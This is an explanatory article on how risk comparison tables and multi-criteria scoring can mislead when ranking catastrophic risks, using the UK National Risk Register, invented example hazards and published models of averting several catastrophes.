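# Comparing catastrophic risks with scores on several criteria: where the method misleads and how to combine the scores

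## What a risk comparison table contains

A risk comparison table scores several dangers so that people with limited money and attention can decide which to deal with first. Each row is a risk, such as a pandemic, a nuclear war, an asteroid strike or an artificial intelligence that escapes human control. Each column is a criterion for comparing the risks, such as likelihood or deaths. A score is the number or label that a risk receives on one criterion, and the makers of the table use the scores to rank the risks. Governments build these tables to plan for emergencies, and philanthropists and researchers use them to argue about which dangers deserve more money. Decision analysts use the same technique, which they call multi-criteria decision analysis, to choose medicines and sites for power stations.

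People use these tables because harms such as deaths and hours without electricity have no common unit, and because hardly anyone can keep ninety risks in mind at once. But a table produces a ranking whatever goes into it, and its makers must decide, for example, which version of a pandemic to score, where one category ends and the next begins, and whether lost money counts as much as lost lives. Some of these decisions can change the ranking even when the risks stay the same.

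### The UK National Risk Register

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026*, published on 14 July 2026, is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment. It contains 95 risks, of which 87 are standalone and 8 are linked scenarios, according to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). The risks include heatwaves, cyber attacks, a collapse of the national power grid and a nuclear miscalculation between countries that are not UK allies.

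Before a risk is scored, the responsible department writes a reasonable worst-case scenario for it, meaning the worst plausible version of the risk once the department has discarded the highly unlikely extremes. It needs a specific scenario because a word like "pandemic" covers anything from a mild new influenza to something far worse than COVID-19, so no single likelihood or death toll fits it. In the pandemic scenario, an unknown pathogen makes up to half the population ill. In the river flooding scenario, a large urban area floods for two weeks and loses electricity and telecommunications for several weeks. In the method paper for an earlier round of the classified assessment, the UK government sensibly argued that without such scenarios, officials might compare the best case of one risk with the worst case of another. However, the scores describe only the chosen scenario, not the whole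 range of what could happen. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that the government stop relying on single scenarios and assess a wider range for each kind of risk. The register already has more than one entry for a few risks, such as flooding, which has separate entries for tidal, river and surface-water floods.

Officials then estimate the chance that the scenario happens at least once in a set period. The period is five years for accidents and natural hazards and two years for malicious acts, because malicious threats change faster. They convert this percentage chance to a score from 1 to 5. The top band starts at 25%, since everything in the register is fairly unlikely. Because the periods differ, a terrorist attack with a 10% chance over two years gets the same score as a flood with a 10% chance over five years, although the attack is about two and a half times as likely in any one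 year.

The UK government scores a scenario's impact on seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, behaviour (such as public outrage), security, international order and the environment. Each dimension receives a score from 0 to 5, based on the scope, scale and duration of the harm the scenario could foreseeably cause. The scores mainly reflect harm inside the UK, even when the event happens abroad. Most dimensions combine several measurements. In the earlier method paper, human welfare included deaths, casualties, evacuations and temporary shelter. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025 edition* (2025) explains the scoring in more detail.

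The likelihood bands and impact labels here are those of the 2026 guide, while the example bands for deaths and cost come from the 2025 edition:

| Score | Likelihood of the scenario | Impact label | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.2% | minor | 1–8 | millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | limited | 9–40 | tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | moderate | 41–200 | hundreds of millions |
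| 4 | 5–25% | significant | 201–1,000 | billions |
| 5 | over 25% | catastrophic | over 1,000 | tens of billions |

The bands for deaths have probably not changed since. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that a "moderate" impact in the 2026 edition still means up to 200 deaths and a cost in the hundreds of millions, which matches the third row of the older bands. If the bands are unchanged, every event with more than 1,000 deaths still gets the same top score for deaths.

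The UK government's only explanation in the 2025 edition of how seven scores become one is that they "are then combined". The Cabinet Office had used the same words for the previous edition in *Risk assessment methodology* (2023). According to the 2026 guide, the most severe consequences across the seven dimensions drive the overall impact. That sounds as if the worst one or two dimensions dominate and the rest hardly count, but it might also describe a weighted average that gives high scores more weight. None of these documents contains a formula, so an outsider with all seven scores still could not work out the overall one.

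The last step is to place each risk on a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood categories against severity categories, which many organisations colour by priority. The earlier method paper used red, amber, yellow and green. A red risk was likely to need its own plan, while more generic planning would do for the others. On the 2026 matrix, a pandemic and the failure of water infrastructure are both in the cell for catastrophic impact and a 5–25% likelihood. A year earlier, the government had put the water failure in the lowest impact band, but it moved the risk to the highest after further analysis indicated much larger effects on essential services. The government also merges some sensitive risks for secrecy, and in the 2025 edition it plotted each merged group at the average of its members' scores. The UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA) 2025 edition* (2025) applies a similar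 method to health hazards and also scores likelihood and impact from 1 to 5.

The matrix leaves out dangers such as climate change, antimicrobial resistance and the evolving impact of artificial intelligence. The government classes these as chronic risks, which harm a country gradually over years, and covers them by other methods in a separate Chronic Risks Analysis. The register therefore doesn't show whether climate change ranks above or below a pandemic.

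The register also leaves out very improbable events. In the earlier method paper, the UK government generally required evidence that a scenario had at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the coming year. (The paper also prints this as 0.00001%, a slip for 0.001%.) Attacks could instead qualify on credible evidence that someone had the intent and the capability and that the country was vulnerable. The 2026 guide gives no figure for the cut-off. If the old one still holds, it comes to about 0.005% over five years, and the lowest likelihood band covers a fortyfold range, while each of the three middle bands covers a fivefold one. The cut-off removes whole scenarios, in addition to the extreme versions of each risk that the departments had already discarded. This may be reasonable for a planner deciding how many generators to buy, but it means the register has never been a list of the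 ways humanity could end.

### Kinds of scale

Whether a score of 4 means twice as much as a score of 2 depends on the type of scale. The psychologist S. S. Stevens set out the usual classification of scales in 1946, and three of his types matter for risk tables.

An ordinal scale gives only an order. The standard example is finishing places in a race, which are 1, 2 and 3 even if the winner beat the runner-up by a second and the runner-up beat the third finisher by ten minutes. Differences and ratios between such numbers mean nothing, so renaming the places 1, 10 and 11 would lose no information.

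On an interval scale, equal differences stand for equal amounts, but the zero is arbitrary. In Celsius, for example, going from 10 to 20 degrees is as large a change as going from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50.

A ratio scale also has a true zero, so ratios between its values are meaningful. Weight, money, probability and number of deaths are all measured on ratio scales. Ten million deaths are twice as many as five million, whatever the unit. This is why it makes sense to calculate expected deaths by multiplying the number of deaths in each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome and adding up the results.

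The UK register converts ratio quantities into scores that carry less information. The likelihood score keeps a fair amount of it, because each boundary between its bands (0.2%, 1%, 5%, 25%) is five times the one before, so a step up of one means very roughly "five times as likely". The correspondence is only rough because a 1.1% chance and a 4.9% chance both score 3, while 4.9% and 5.1% receive different scores. The overall impact score is harder to interpret, because an unpublished procedure combines public outrage, damage to rivers and deaths into a single number. There is no reason to think that the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. It is safest to treat the impact score as ordinal, which rules out most of the arithmetic that people commonly do with such scores.

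### Weights and aggregation rules

A weight is a number that sets how much a change on one criterion counts relative to a change on another. Someone looking for a flat uses weights without noticing when they accept ten more minutes on the train for an extra room. In a risk table, the weights might set how many pounds of economic damage are treated as being as bad as one death.

A table can imply a trade-off between criteria even if nobody wrote one down. Suppose a reader of the UK bands assumes that a 4 for deaths and a 4 for economic cost are equally bad. The fourth band starts at 201 deaths and at £1 billion, so the reader is implicitly valuing a death at about £5 million. The same calculation gives about £1.1 million at the bottom of the second band, which starts at 9 deaths and £10 million, and about £10 million at the bottom of the fifth. The value rises because the death bands grow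 about fivefold at each step and the cost bands tenfold. It seems unlikely that anyone meant a death to count for nine times as much money in a large disaster as in a small one. The government may well correct for this when it combines the scores, but it hasn't published its procedure, so outsiders can't tell.

An aggregation rule turns the scores on all criteria into one ranking. Taking the average and taking the highest score are two such rules, and they can rank the same scenarios differently. Suppose one scenario scores 5 on human welfare and 1 on each of the six other criteria, while a second scores 3 on all seven. The second is worse by the average, at 3 against about 1.6, but the first is worse by the highest score, at 5 against 3.

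### Global catastrophic and existential risk

In the UK register, "catastrophic" can mean a little over a thousand deaths. Writers on global catastrophic risks use the word for much larger events, those that seriously harm human civilisation worldwide. How much harm counts as serious is a matter of convention. Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, who edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), counted a disaster with 10 million deaths and excluded one with 10,000, but set no exact threshold in between.

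Existential risk is a narrower term, and people define it in two ways. In the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, the US Congress tied it to human extinction. Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), also included outcomes in which people survive but humanity permanently and drastically loses its potential. A war that killed 2 billion people and permanently ended industrial society would be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition but not under the Act. The scores in two tables' "existential risk" columns may therefore measure different things.

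### Four invented hazards

The figures for real risks are disputed, so it is hard to tell whether a strange ranking comes from the method or the data. The examples here therefore use invented hazards, whose figures are exact by assumption. The world has 8 billion people, and each hazard occurs at most once in a fixed period that is the same for all hazards.

| Hazard | Chance of occurring in the period | Deaths if it occurs |
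|---|---|---|
| P | 20% | 5 million |
| Q | 2% | 500 million |
| R | 0.8% | 50 million in nine cases of ten, everyone in the tenth |
| S | 0.1% | 2 billion or everyone, with equal chance |

P and Q have one possible death toll each, and R and S have two each. The odds in the last column apply only once the hazard has occurred, so the one case in ten for R is a tenth of the 0.8%, or 0.08%. "Everyone" means all 8 billion people, which is human extinction and so an existential catastrophe on either definition.

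## Stating the decision and defining the scenarios

Among the four invented hazards, Q has the most expected deaths at 10 million, followed by R with 6.76 million, S with 5 million and P with 1 million. People who consult a risk table usually want to know where the next sum of money would do most good or how to divide a whole budget, and ranking the hazards by expected deaths is not enough to answer either question.

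Governments use one assessment for several purposes. According to the UK Government's *Fact Sheet 2*, an early version of the National Security Risk Assessment was meant to "compare, assess and prioritise" all major disruptive risks. It gave the most weight to the most likely and most harmful risks, and the most important were then placed in three tiers. Someone can judge the size of a risk from its likelihood and harm, but not how much a particular programme would reduce it or what that would cost.

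### Size, the next dollar and the whole budget

Baum and Barrett (2018) point out in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk* that large risks don't necessarily offer good opportunities for reduction, because an action may barely affect a large risk or cost too much. They measure an action's cost-effectiveness by multiplying the fall in the probability of catastrophe by the catastrophe's severity, then dividing by the action's cost. They acknowledge that they simplify comparisons by treating all global catastrophes as equally severe. The invented hazards here differ greatly in severity, so the calculation has to include it.

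Suppose there is one project on offer for each hazard, and a funder must buy all of it or none.

| Hazard | Expected deaths | Cost of project | Cut in expected deaths | Expected deaths averted | Averted per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 million | $2 billion | 50% | 500,000 | 250,000 |
| Q | 10 million | $20 billion | 10% | 1 million | 50,000 |
| R | 6.76 million | $10 billion | 10% | 676,000 | 67,600 |
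| S | 5 million | $5 billion | 20% | 1 million | 200,000 |

Per dollar, the order is P, S, R, Q, the reverse of the order by size. The figures are convenient but not absurd, since a cheap vaccine against a fairly common disease could easily do more per dollar than a treaty that slightly lowers the chance of a war.

P is the best buy per dollar, but a funder with exactly $5 billion should skip it. P's project would leave $3 billion, too little for any of the others, so the funder would avert only 500,000 expected deaths. S's project would use the whole budget and avert a million. Baum and Barrett compare this to packing a knapsack, where a bulky item may or may not be worth the several smaller ones it displaces. If funders can buy part of a project, they need not leave money unspent. But returns usually fall as spending grows, so they should compare what the next million dollars would do for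 each hazard. Philanthropists often approximate this by scoring importance, tractability and neglectedness.

Size still matters because it limits what a project can achieve. No project against P can avert more than 1 million expected deaths. When risks differ enough in size, size can also outweigh every other criterion. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* compares the effects of spending $250 billion on biological threats, assuming a 20% reduction for smaller events but only 1% for existential risk. Reducing extinction risk still comes out at least 100 times more cost-effective than standard biosecurity, because the calculation counts an enormous number of future life-years. The twentyfold disadvantage in tractability doesn't change that conclusion, but a much larger one could. If the same money cut extinction risk by only 0.001%, the cost per life-year would rise a thousandfold,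 and a hundredfold advantage would disappear.

Some of the best actions help with several risks at once, so a table with one row per risk has no row for them. Spare capacity in supply chains would help after many kinds of disaster, and food stockpiles would help after a nuclear war, an asteroid strike or a large eruption. Baum and Barrett note that when one action reduces two risks, it matters less which of the two is larger. It matters more when an action reduces one risk and increases another, because the decision then depends on the net change. Their example is the launch of an artificial superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than people, which might cause a catastrophe or help prevent the others. Anyone deciding on such a launch would need to know the sizes of all these risks.

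### Why projects that pass alone may fail together

The table of projects assumes that each project's value doesn't depend on which others go ahead. This is reasonable for small projects, but Martin and Pindyck (2015) showed in *Averting Catastrophes* that it fails when projects are large compared with the economy.

In their simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to strike at a future date unless society prevents them. Each halves consumption at that date, so the two together leave a quarter. Preventing one costs 35% of consumption, both today and at the future date. Welfare is minus the sum of 1/C over the two dates, where C is consumption and today's level before any spending on prevention is 1, so an extra dollar is worth four times as much to a society with half the consumption.

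With no prevention, welfare is −(1 + 4) = −5. Preventing one catastrophe leaves consumption of 0.65 today and 0.325 later, which raises welfare to −4.62. Preventing both leaves consumption of 0.4225 at each date, and welfare is −4.73. So preventing both is better than preventing neither, but preventing only one is best.

An ordinary cost-benefit test would have approved both. Society would give up as much as 40% of its consumption to prevent one catastrophe while the other still threatens, and doing so costs only 35%. Once it has prevented one, it would give up at most 33% of its remaining consumption to prevent the other. Society then expects to be richer in the future, so losing consumption to the remaining catastrophe matters less. It has also already paid to prevent the first, so giving up another dollar is a greater sacrifice.

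Martin and Pindyck's full model lets many types of catastrophe strike at random, each at its own average rate. Each strike permanently cuts consumption by some fraction. For catastrophe *i*, the benefit *w*ᵢ is the largest share of consumption that society would give up forever to eliminate it, and the cost *τ*ᵢ is the share it would actually have to give up. A number *η* expresses how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer (the example above used *η* = 2). The model then converts benefits and costs into units of welfare:

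*B*ᵢ = (1 − *w*ᵢ)^(1−*η*) − 1 and *K*ᵢ = (1 − *τ*ᵢ)^(1−*η*) − 1

Society should choose the set of catastrophes that makes this fraction as large as possible:

(1 + the sum of the *B*ᵢ) ÷ (the product of the (1 + *K*ᵢ))

In Martin and Pindyck's summary of the rule, benefits add and costs multiply. If society is already averting catastrophe 1, it should also avert catastrophe 2 only if *B*₂/*K*₂ is greater than 1 + *B*₁. If catastrophe 2 were the only threat, a ratio above 1 would be enough.

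This also rules out working down a list. In another of their examples, catastrophe 1 has *B* = 1 and *K* = 0.5, while catastrophes 2 and 3 each have *B* = 0.6 and *K* = 0.25.

| Catastrophes averted | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 ÷ 1.5 | 1.33 |
| 1 and 2 | 2.6 ÷ 1.875 | 1.39 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 3.2 ÷ 2.34 | 1.37 |
| 2 and 3 | 2.2 ÷ 1.56 | 1.41 |

Catastrophe 1 is the best single choice. A planner who starts there adds one more, finds that adding the third makes things worse, and stops at 1.39. But the best set leaves out catastrophe 1. In general, the planner has to compare every possible set, and with seven catastrophes there are 128.

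Martin and Pindyck applied the rule to rough figures for seven real threats: a mega-virus, climate change, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. Averting any one of them passes a cost-benefit test on its own. At *η* = 2, society should avert all but climate change and earthquakes. At *η* = 4, it should avert all but bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes. A higher *η* gives more weight to severe losses, and in their figures a climate catastrophe is rarer but more severe than bioterrorism. They call the numbers speculative and largely illustrative, so the results are not a case against climate policy.

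A foundation can probably ignore this problem, since its grants don't change how much an extra dollar is worth to society, but a government considering several permanent taxes of a few percent cannot. The problem also arises when each project is small but there are many of them. If many projects are each worth 2% of consumption and cost 1.5%, then in the model only about 17 are worth doing when *η* = 2, and about six when *η* = 4.

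The model is much less useful for extinction. It measures losses in consumption, and when *η* is above 1, welfare falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. Martin and Pindyck therefore have to assume that extreme losses are sufficiently unlikely. They convert deaths into lost consumption by treating the loss of a given share of the population as at least five times as bad as the loss of the same share of consumption, an approach they develop further in *Averting Catastrophes that Kill*. A multiplier of five makes sense for a pandemic that kills 2% of people but can't sensibly be applied to one that kills everyone.

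### Typical events and worst cases

The figure these calculations use for each hazard depends on which version of the hazard the table describes. R is the clearest example. It kills 50 million people in nine cases out of ten and 8 billion in the tenth. Scoring R by the typical event alone gives 0.8% × 50 million, or 0.4 million expected deaths, and ranks it last. Counting both outcomes gives 0.8% × (0.9 × 50 million + 0.1 × 8 billion), or 6.76 million, and ranks it second, because the rarer outcome accounts for about 95% of the total.

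Scoring the worst case instead can overstate the risk if the table pairs the worst death toll with the chance of *any* version of the hazard.

| Hazard | Milder event, full chance of the hazard | Worst event, full chance of the hazard | Worst event, its own chance | All outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Q | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| R | 0.4 | 64 | 6.4 | 6.76 |
| S | 2 | 8 | 4 | 5 |

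The figures are expected deaths, in millions. R ranks last in the first column and first in the second, and neither figure is close to the true one. S's two outcomes are equally typical, so the first column uses the milder one, but R would rank last in that column with either outcome.

Officials have put mismatched figures side by side. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* reproduces a 2018 briefing to the new health secretary that put the likelihood of an influenza pandemic at 3% a year, because there had been three in the twentieth century, and the deaths in a reasonable worst case at 750,000. Both numbers may have been sound, but the 3% is the chance of any influenza pandemic, and the 750,000 is the toll of an unusually bad one. Multiplying them gives 22,500 deaths a year, which would be the expected toll only if every influenza pandemic were as bad as the worst case.

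The remedy is to define several scenarios for each hazard that don't overlap, give each one its own probability, and add up the results. This takes more work, and for some hazards the probabilities will be little better than guesses. Still, a rough guess at R's second outcome would bring R's score much closer to the truth than leaving it out.

### Splitting and merging hazards

There is no single correct way to divide risks into hazards. Suppose Q is a pandemic that could come from either of two families of virus, each with a 1% chance. A table that lists them separately shows two risks with 5 million expected deaths each. Both tie with S, and R moves to first place. Or suppose R and S both come from new technologies and the table merges them. The merged row has 11.76 million expected deaths and ranks above Q. Total expected deaths are 22.76 million however the hazards are grouped.

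Before COVID-19, the UK's national risk register had separate entries for pandemic influenza and emerging infectious diseases. *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, which Sam Hilton submitted to a House of Lords committee, states that the register listed up to 100 deaths for emerging diseases, while according to other assessments available in 2017, non-influenza pandemics could kill millions. The Department of Health planned around influenza. The separate entries and the mild scenario together caused the problem, since a single entry for all pandemics could hardly have had a worst case of 100 deaths.

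Merging similar scenarios can also make a comparison understate risk. Under the method paper for an earlier UK assessment, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), departments were supposed to avoid several scenarios with very similar consequences. Officials could also leave out a risk if its impact resembled that of a more likely one. This suits planning, because one plan can cover two similar disasters, but a comparison loses the probability of whatever is left out. For example, the extinction outcomes of S and R have the same death toll, with chances of 0.05% and 0.08%. Under this rule, the table could omit S's outcome and its 4 million expected deaths. Participants at a UK government workshop in July 2014 complained that it wasn't clear when to merge several scenarios into one, according to a record also published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024).

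A better principle, from Martin and Pindyck, is to draw the boundaries around what a policy can do. If one policy would stop both nuclear and biological terrorism, they treat the two as a single catastrophe. If a policy can remove only 20% of a threat, they split the threat into the 20% that the policy eliminates and the 80% that it doesn't affect. The number of rows then depends on the policy options. Comparing projects is also less sensitive to how the risks are divided than comparing the risks themselves. For example, a vaccine that averts 500,000 expected deaths averts the same number whether the table puts them in one row or three.

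### Time horizon and discounting

If every hazard has the same chance each year, a longer horizon multiplies all the risks by roughly the same factor and the order stays as it was. It's a different matter when the chances change. Suppose S comes from a technology that is still developing, so that its chance doubles each period, from 0.1% to 0.2% to 0.4%, while the others stay constant. Over one period S ranks third. Over three periods it accounts for about 35 million expected deaths, against 30 million for Q and 20 million for R, and it ranks first. (This ignores the small chance that an earlier catastrophe leaves nobody for a later one to kill.)

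A separate problem arises for frequent hazards when a table scores the chance of *at least one* occurrence, as the UK register does. Multiplying that chance by the deaths from one occurrence understates the expected deaths, because it leaves out repeats. Over ten periods, P would strike twice and kill 10 million people on average. The chance that it strikes at least once is 89%, and multiplying that by 5 million deaths gives only about 4.5 million.

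Official time horizons vary widely. Until 2019 the UK had a five-year assessment for domestic emergencies and a 20-year one for national security. It then merged them, and Hilton says the new process looked two years ahead and left out much of the longer-term thinking. He thinks two years is too short for risks from new technologies and for floods and wildfires, where protection may take years to build. The US assessment of global catastrophic risk, which Congress ordered in the 2022 Act, covers the next 30 years (RAND, 2024).

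A discount rate makes later losses count for less. At 3% a year, the weight given to a loss halves about every 23 years. If each period in the example lasts that long, and losses in the first period count in full, the three-period totals become 17.5 million for Q, 15 million for S and 12 million for R, which puts Q first again.

Most economists discount money, partly because they expect future people to be richer. It is much less clear that a death in 2070 matters less than a death today. Baum and Barrett value all welfare equally, whenever it occurs. Martin and Pindyck use a time preference rate of 2% a year in their rough figures, but note that some economists set it at zero on ethical grounds. They regard the rate as a choice for policymakers. In their seven-catastrophe exercise, averting all seven is right only if both this rate and *η* are low.

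### Boyd and Wilson's test

In a 2023 paper in *Risk Analysis*, Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson varied several of these choices together. They invented six risks, A to F, with different probabilities and consequences, and compared them only by expected fatalities. They changed the scenario (a challenging case or the worst case), the time horizon (one year or 50), the discount rate (0% or 3%) and the decision rule. The priority order changed in seven of the eight analyses.

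The exercise shows that ordinary choices, each of which a careful official could defend, are enough to reorder a list of risks. Because the six risks are invented, it doesn't show that seven out of eight real registers would rank their risks differently under other assumptions. Risks of very different sizes might keep their order throughout. Readers of a published register often can't tell which choices its makers made, and Boyd and Wilson argue that the public has never had a chance to approve those choices.

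They also plotted the six risks by likelihood and impact. Risks B, D and F were close together in the high-priority corner, although D had 20 times as many expected deaths as B. They therefore recommend that governments first agree on the type of scenario, the timeframe and the discount rate, and then publish the expected consequences as numbers, in order, without a risk matrix.

The other half of Boyd and Wilson's paper concerns risks that are left out of the comparison. They examined five national risk assessments and found few if any global catastrophic or existential risks in them. Kevin Kohler's separate review of nine found much the same. Norway's assessment mentioned in one sentence that a large volcanic eruption could cool the earth by several degrees, but did not discuss the global consequences further. Yet the European Commission recommends that assessments include any risk, however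 rare, whose likely impact exceeds 0.6% of gross national income, and that they look ahead at least 25 to 35 years.

To see how much this leaves out, Boyd and Wilson considered only the existential versions of these catastrophes and ignored the milder, more likely ones. Several still had a higher expected toll per year than all typical natural hazards combined, even with a one-year horizon and even when they counted only people alive today. The argument therefore doesn't depend on caring about distant generations.

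It does depend on the probabilities, which Boyd and Wilson agree are very uncertain. But the probabilities don't have to be high. A 1 in 100,000 chance per year of killing 8 billion people comes to 80,000 expected deaths a year. The Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004, the Myanmar cyclone of 2008 and the Haiti earthquake of 2010 killed about 200,000 people each, which together is under 30,000 a year averaged over 2000 to 2023. Actual deaths are also concentrated in the worst events. By Boyd and Wilson's count, the official COVID-19 toll made up 95% of disaster deaths this century, so a register that scored only typical disasters would have missed most of the harm.

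### When one planning scenario is enough

Emergency planners have good reasons to prefer a single scenario. A hospital has to order a definite number of beds, and a probability distribution doesn't give its managers that number. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience* explains that UK departments and local emergency forums use the national scenarios to write response plans and build their capabilities. Participants in the 2014 workshop said the approach was simple, easy to explain to ministers and detailed enough to show what equipment and staff an emergency would require. They also said that local planners given a range of scenarios might not know where in it their own area belonged, and that looking at the absolute worst case could paralyse responders.

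For R, a planner would sensibly choose the event with 50 million deaths, because a recovery plan is useless if nobody survives. But the outcome with no survivors accounts for nearly all of R's expected deaths and is the main reason to spend money on *preventing* R. If the planner's scenario is used in a table for comparing risks, R gets 0.4 million expected deaths and comes last, and a government choosing what to prevent may well pass over it. The conflict is sharpest for hazards like R, where most of the expected harm lies in outcomes that no response could handle.

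Hilton found evidence that something similar happens in the UK. The influenza scenario was based on what was "reasonable for the NHS to plan for", so its severity partly reflected what the government expected of the health service. The government then used the same scenarios to map and compare the risks. Departments may also differ in how severe a scenario they consider reasonable. The financial crisis in the 2020 register appeared to be ten times less likely and 10,000 times less harmful than in other government estimates. The difference between that entry and the influenza one partly reflects what each department considered reasonable.

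A single scenario can be inadequate even for preparation. NHS Providers (2024), in its summary of the Covid-19 Inquiry's findings, lists too much reliance on one scenario, pandemic influenza, as the first of five flaws. Mark Sedwill, a former cabinet secretary, told the Inquiry that the government was slow to act in early 2020 because it thought too much about whether the reasonable worst case would happen and too little about what was likely to happen (Civil Service World, *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*).

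In its reply to the Inquiry, the UK Government (2025) agreed that it should not base risk assessment solely on one reasonable worst case. It promised to refer more prominently to variations and additional scenarios. This should improve plans, but it will improve the comparison of risks only if officials also give each scenario its own probability and count every scenario when they rank the risk.

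## Choosing criteria that do not overlap

After settling which scenarios to compare, people choose the criteria for scoring them. The list tends to grow because each new criterion sounds like a reason to take some danger seriously, and people are reluctant to argue against it. But if *k* of *n* equally weighted criteria measure the same thing, that thing carries *k*/*n* of the total weight, an error called double counting.

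Suppose a table gives equal weight to likelihood, lack of warning, severity, irreversibility and harm to future generations. The last three scores depend mostly on whether the hazard could wipe out humanity or cripple it for good, so that one concern gets 60% of the weight. If the table kept only severity of these three, the concern would get a third.

Here are invented scores for the four hazards, from 1 to 5, where 5 is worst:

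| Hazard | Likelihood | Lack of warning | Severity | Irreversibility | Future generations | First three | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 12 |
| Q | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| R | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| S | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 17 |

Using five criteria instead of three reverses the ranking from P, Q, R, S to S, R, Q, P, even though the information about the hazards has not changed.

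The shorter table could still give extinction the wrong weight. Someone who thinks the danger of extinction deserves 60% of the weight, or 99%, can give a single criterion that weight. The longer table is flawed because the number of columns set the weight on extinction, and nobody chose it.

Deciding whether two criteria measure the same thing also takes some judgement. Severity might mean the deaths of people now alive, while harm to future generations might mean the loss of everyone who would have lived later. Someone who cares about both losses could reasonably keep both criteria and drop irreversibility, which is bad here mainly because of its effect on the future. On the four remaining criteria, R and S tie at 12 and P and Q tie at 11.

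### Leaving out something that matters

A criterion that isn't in the table has a weight of zero. If the table includes only deaths, for example, a month-long power cut that kills nobody counts as harmless.

People listing their objectives for a decision leave out more than they realise. *Behavioural decision theory for multi-criteria decision analysis* (Morton and Fasolo, 2009) describes experiments in which people listed their objectives and then picked out the relevant ones from a longer list. Typically, they had thought of only about half of the relevant objectives themselves. *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis* (Montibeller and von Winterfeldt, 2015) attributes such omissions partly to some objectives coming to mind less readily than others. It suggests prompting people with general categories, asking them to imagine good and bad outcomes, and interviewing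 groups with different interests.

Montibeller and von Winterfeldt also regard a long list as fairly harmless, because decision-makers can later give a weight of zero to any criterion they don't want. If nobody does this and the table is equally weighted, the unwanted criteria still count, so it is safer to start with a long list and remove them before scoring anything.

### Separating ends from means

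The decision analyst Ralph Keeney distinguishes fundamental objectives, which people value for their own sake, from means objectives, which matter because they lead to something else. One test is to ask why each criterion matters. If the answer is another criterion in the table, the first is probably a means objective, and scoring both counts the same harm twice.

A table might have one column for the number of nuclear warheads and another for expected deaths from nuclear war. The number of warheads matters only because more warheads could kill more people or make a war more likely, so it belongs in the estimate of expected deaths and doesn't need its own column. The quality of the evidence for a risk also matters only because it affects how much to trust the estimate of the risk's probability.

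The UK register's dimension for essential services is harder to classify. A long power cut is bad partly because people die and businesses close, which the register also scores under human welfare and the economy. But a week in the cold and dark is unpleasant even for people who survive it and lose no money. In a careful table, the essential services column would cover only hardship that the other columns miss.

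When nobody can measure the end directly, analysts sometimes use a proxy, which is an indirect measure of it. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt give the example of a power station's emissions, which are easier to measure than the illness they cause. Even when the table contains no duplicate, people can give a proxy too much weight. Participants in a 1987 experiment by Fischer and colleagues did this with emissions compared with illness, according to *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice* (Marttunen, Belton and Lienert, 2018). Montibeller and von Winterfeldt recommend modelling how the proxy affects the end and then weighting the end.

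### Preferential independence

Most tables score each criterion separately and add the scores. This makes sense only if the criteria are mutually preferentially independent, meaning that when some criteria are held at fixed levels, a person's preferences about the rest don't depend on what those levels are. Someone who likes red wine with beef and white wine with fish violates this condition, because their score for a wine depends on the food.

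One way to test whether scores on separate criteria can be added is to rank two risks that are equal on one criterion, then change that criterion by the same amount for both and rank them again. When scores are added, the change shifts both totals equally, so it can't alter their order. If it alters the order people endorse, adding separate scores is the wrong method.

Likelihood fails this test as soon as a table contains more than one kind of harm. Suppose a government treats $10 million of damage as being as bad as one death, and compares two disasters by expected harm:

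| Disaster | Chance | Deaths | Expected harm if neither causes damage | Expected harm if each causes $50 billion of damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 1,000 | 20 | 120 |
| B | 1% | 2,500 | 25 | 75 |

Harm here is measured in deaths or their equivalent, with $50 billion of damage counted as 5,000 deaths. Disaster B is worse than disaster A when neither causes damage, but A is worse when both cause the same damage, because the damage adds to the harm of both and A's higher probability then matters more. No weighted sum of separate scores for probability, deaths and damage could produce both orders. The solution is to add up the harms first and then multiply the total by the probability.

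The scores for the invented hazards have this fault too. Likelihood and severity add up to 6 for all four hazards, although their expected deaths range from 1 million to 10 million, so lack of warning alone determined the order in the three-criterion version. Lack of warning isn't independent either, since a week's notice is valuable before a flood that people can escape but nearly worthless before a catastrophe they can't.

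Analysts have known about this condition for decades but often don't check it. In the thesis *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, Pöyhönen (1998) observes that criteria often fail the condition and that most users never test it. They add the scores anyway because addition is simple and makes weights easy to interpret. Morton and Fasolo warn that criteria that aren't truly independent are a serious trap for unwary analysts.

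### Correlation is a different matter

Two criteria can be correlated and still measure separate concerns. Deaths and economic damage are correlated because large disasters usually kill more people and cost more money. But if two disasters killed the same number of people and one cost ten times as much, most people would consider the expensive one worse. If the cost column were removed because of the correlation, a cyber attack that killed nobody but caused billions of pounds of damage would look harmless.

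Whether criteria overlap depends on what they mean, so they can overlap without being strongly correlated. A government might have one column for deaths worldwide and another for deaths among its own citizens. The two may be almost uncorrelated across a list of foreign wars and domestic floods, but the table still counts every citizen's death twice. If the government wants its own citizens to count for more, it should say how much more.

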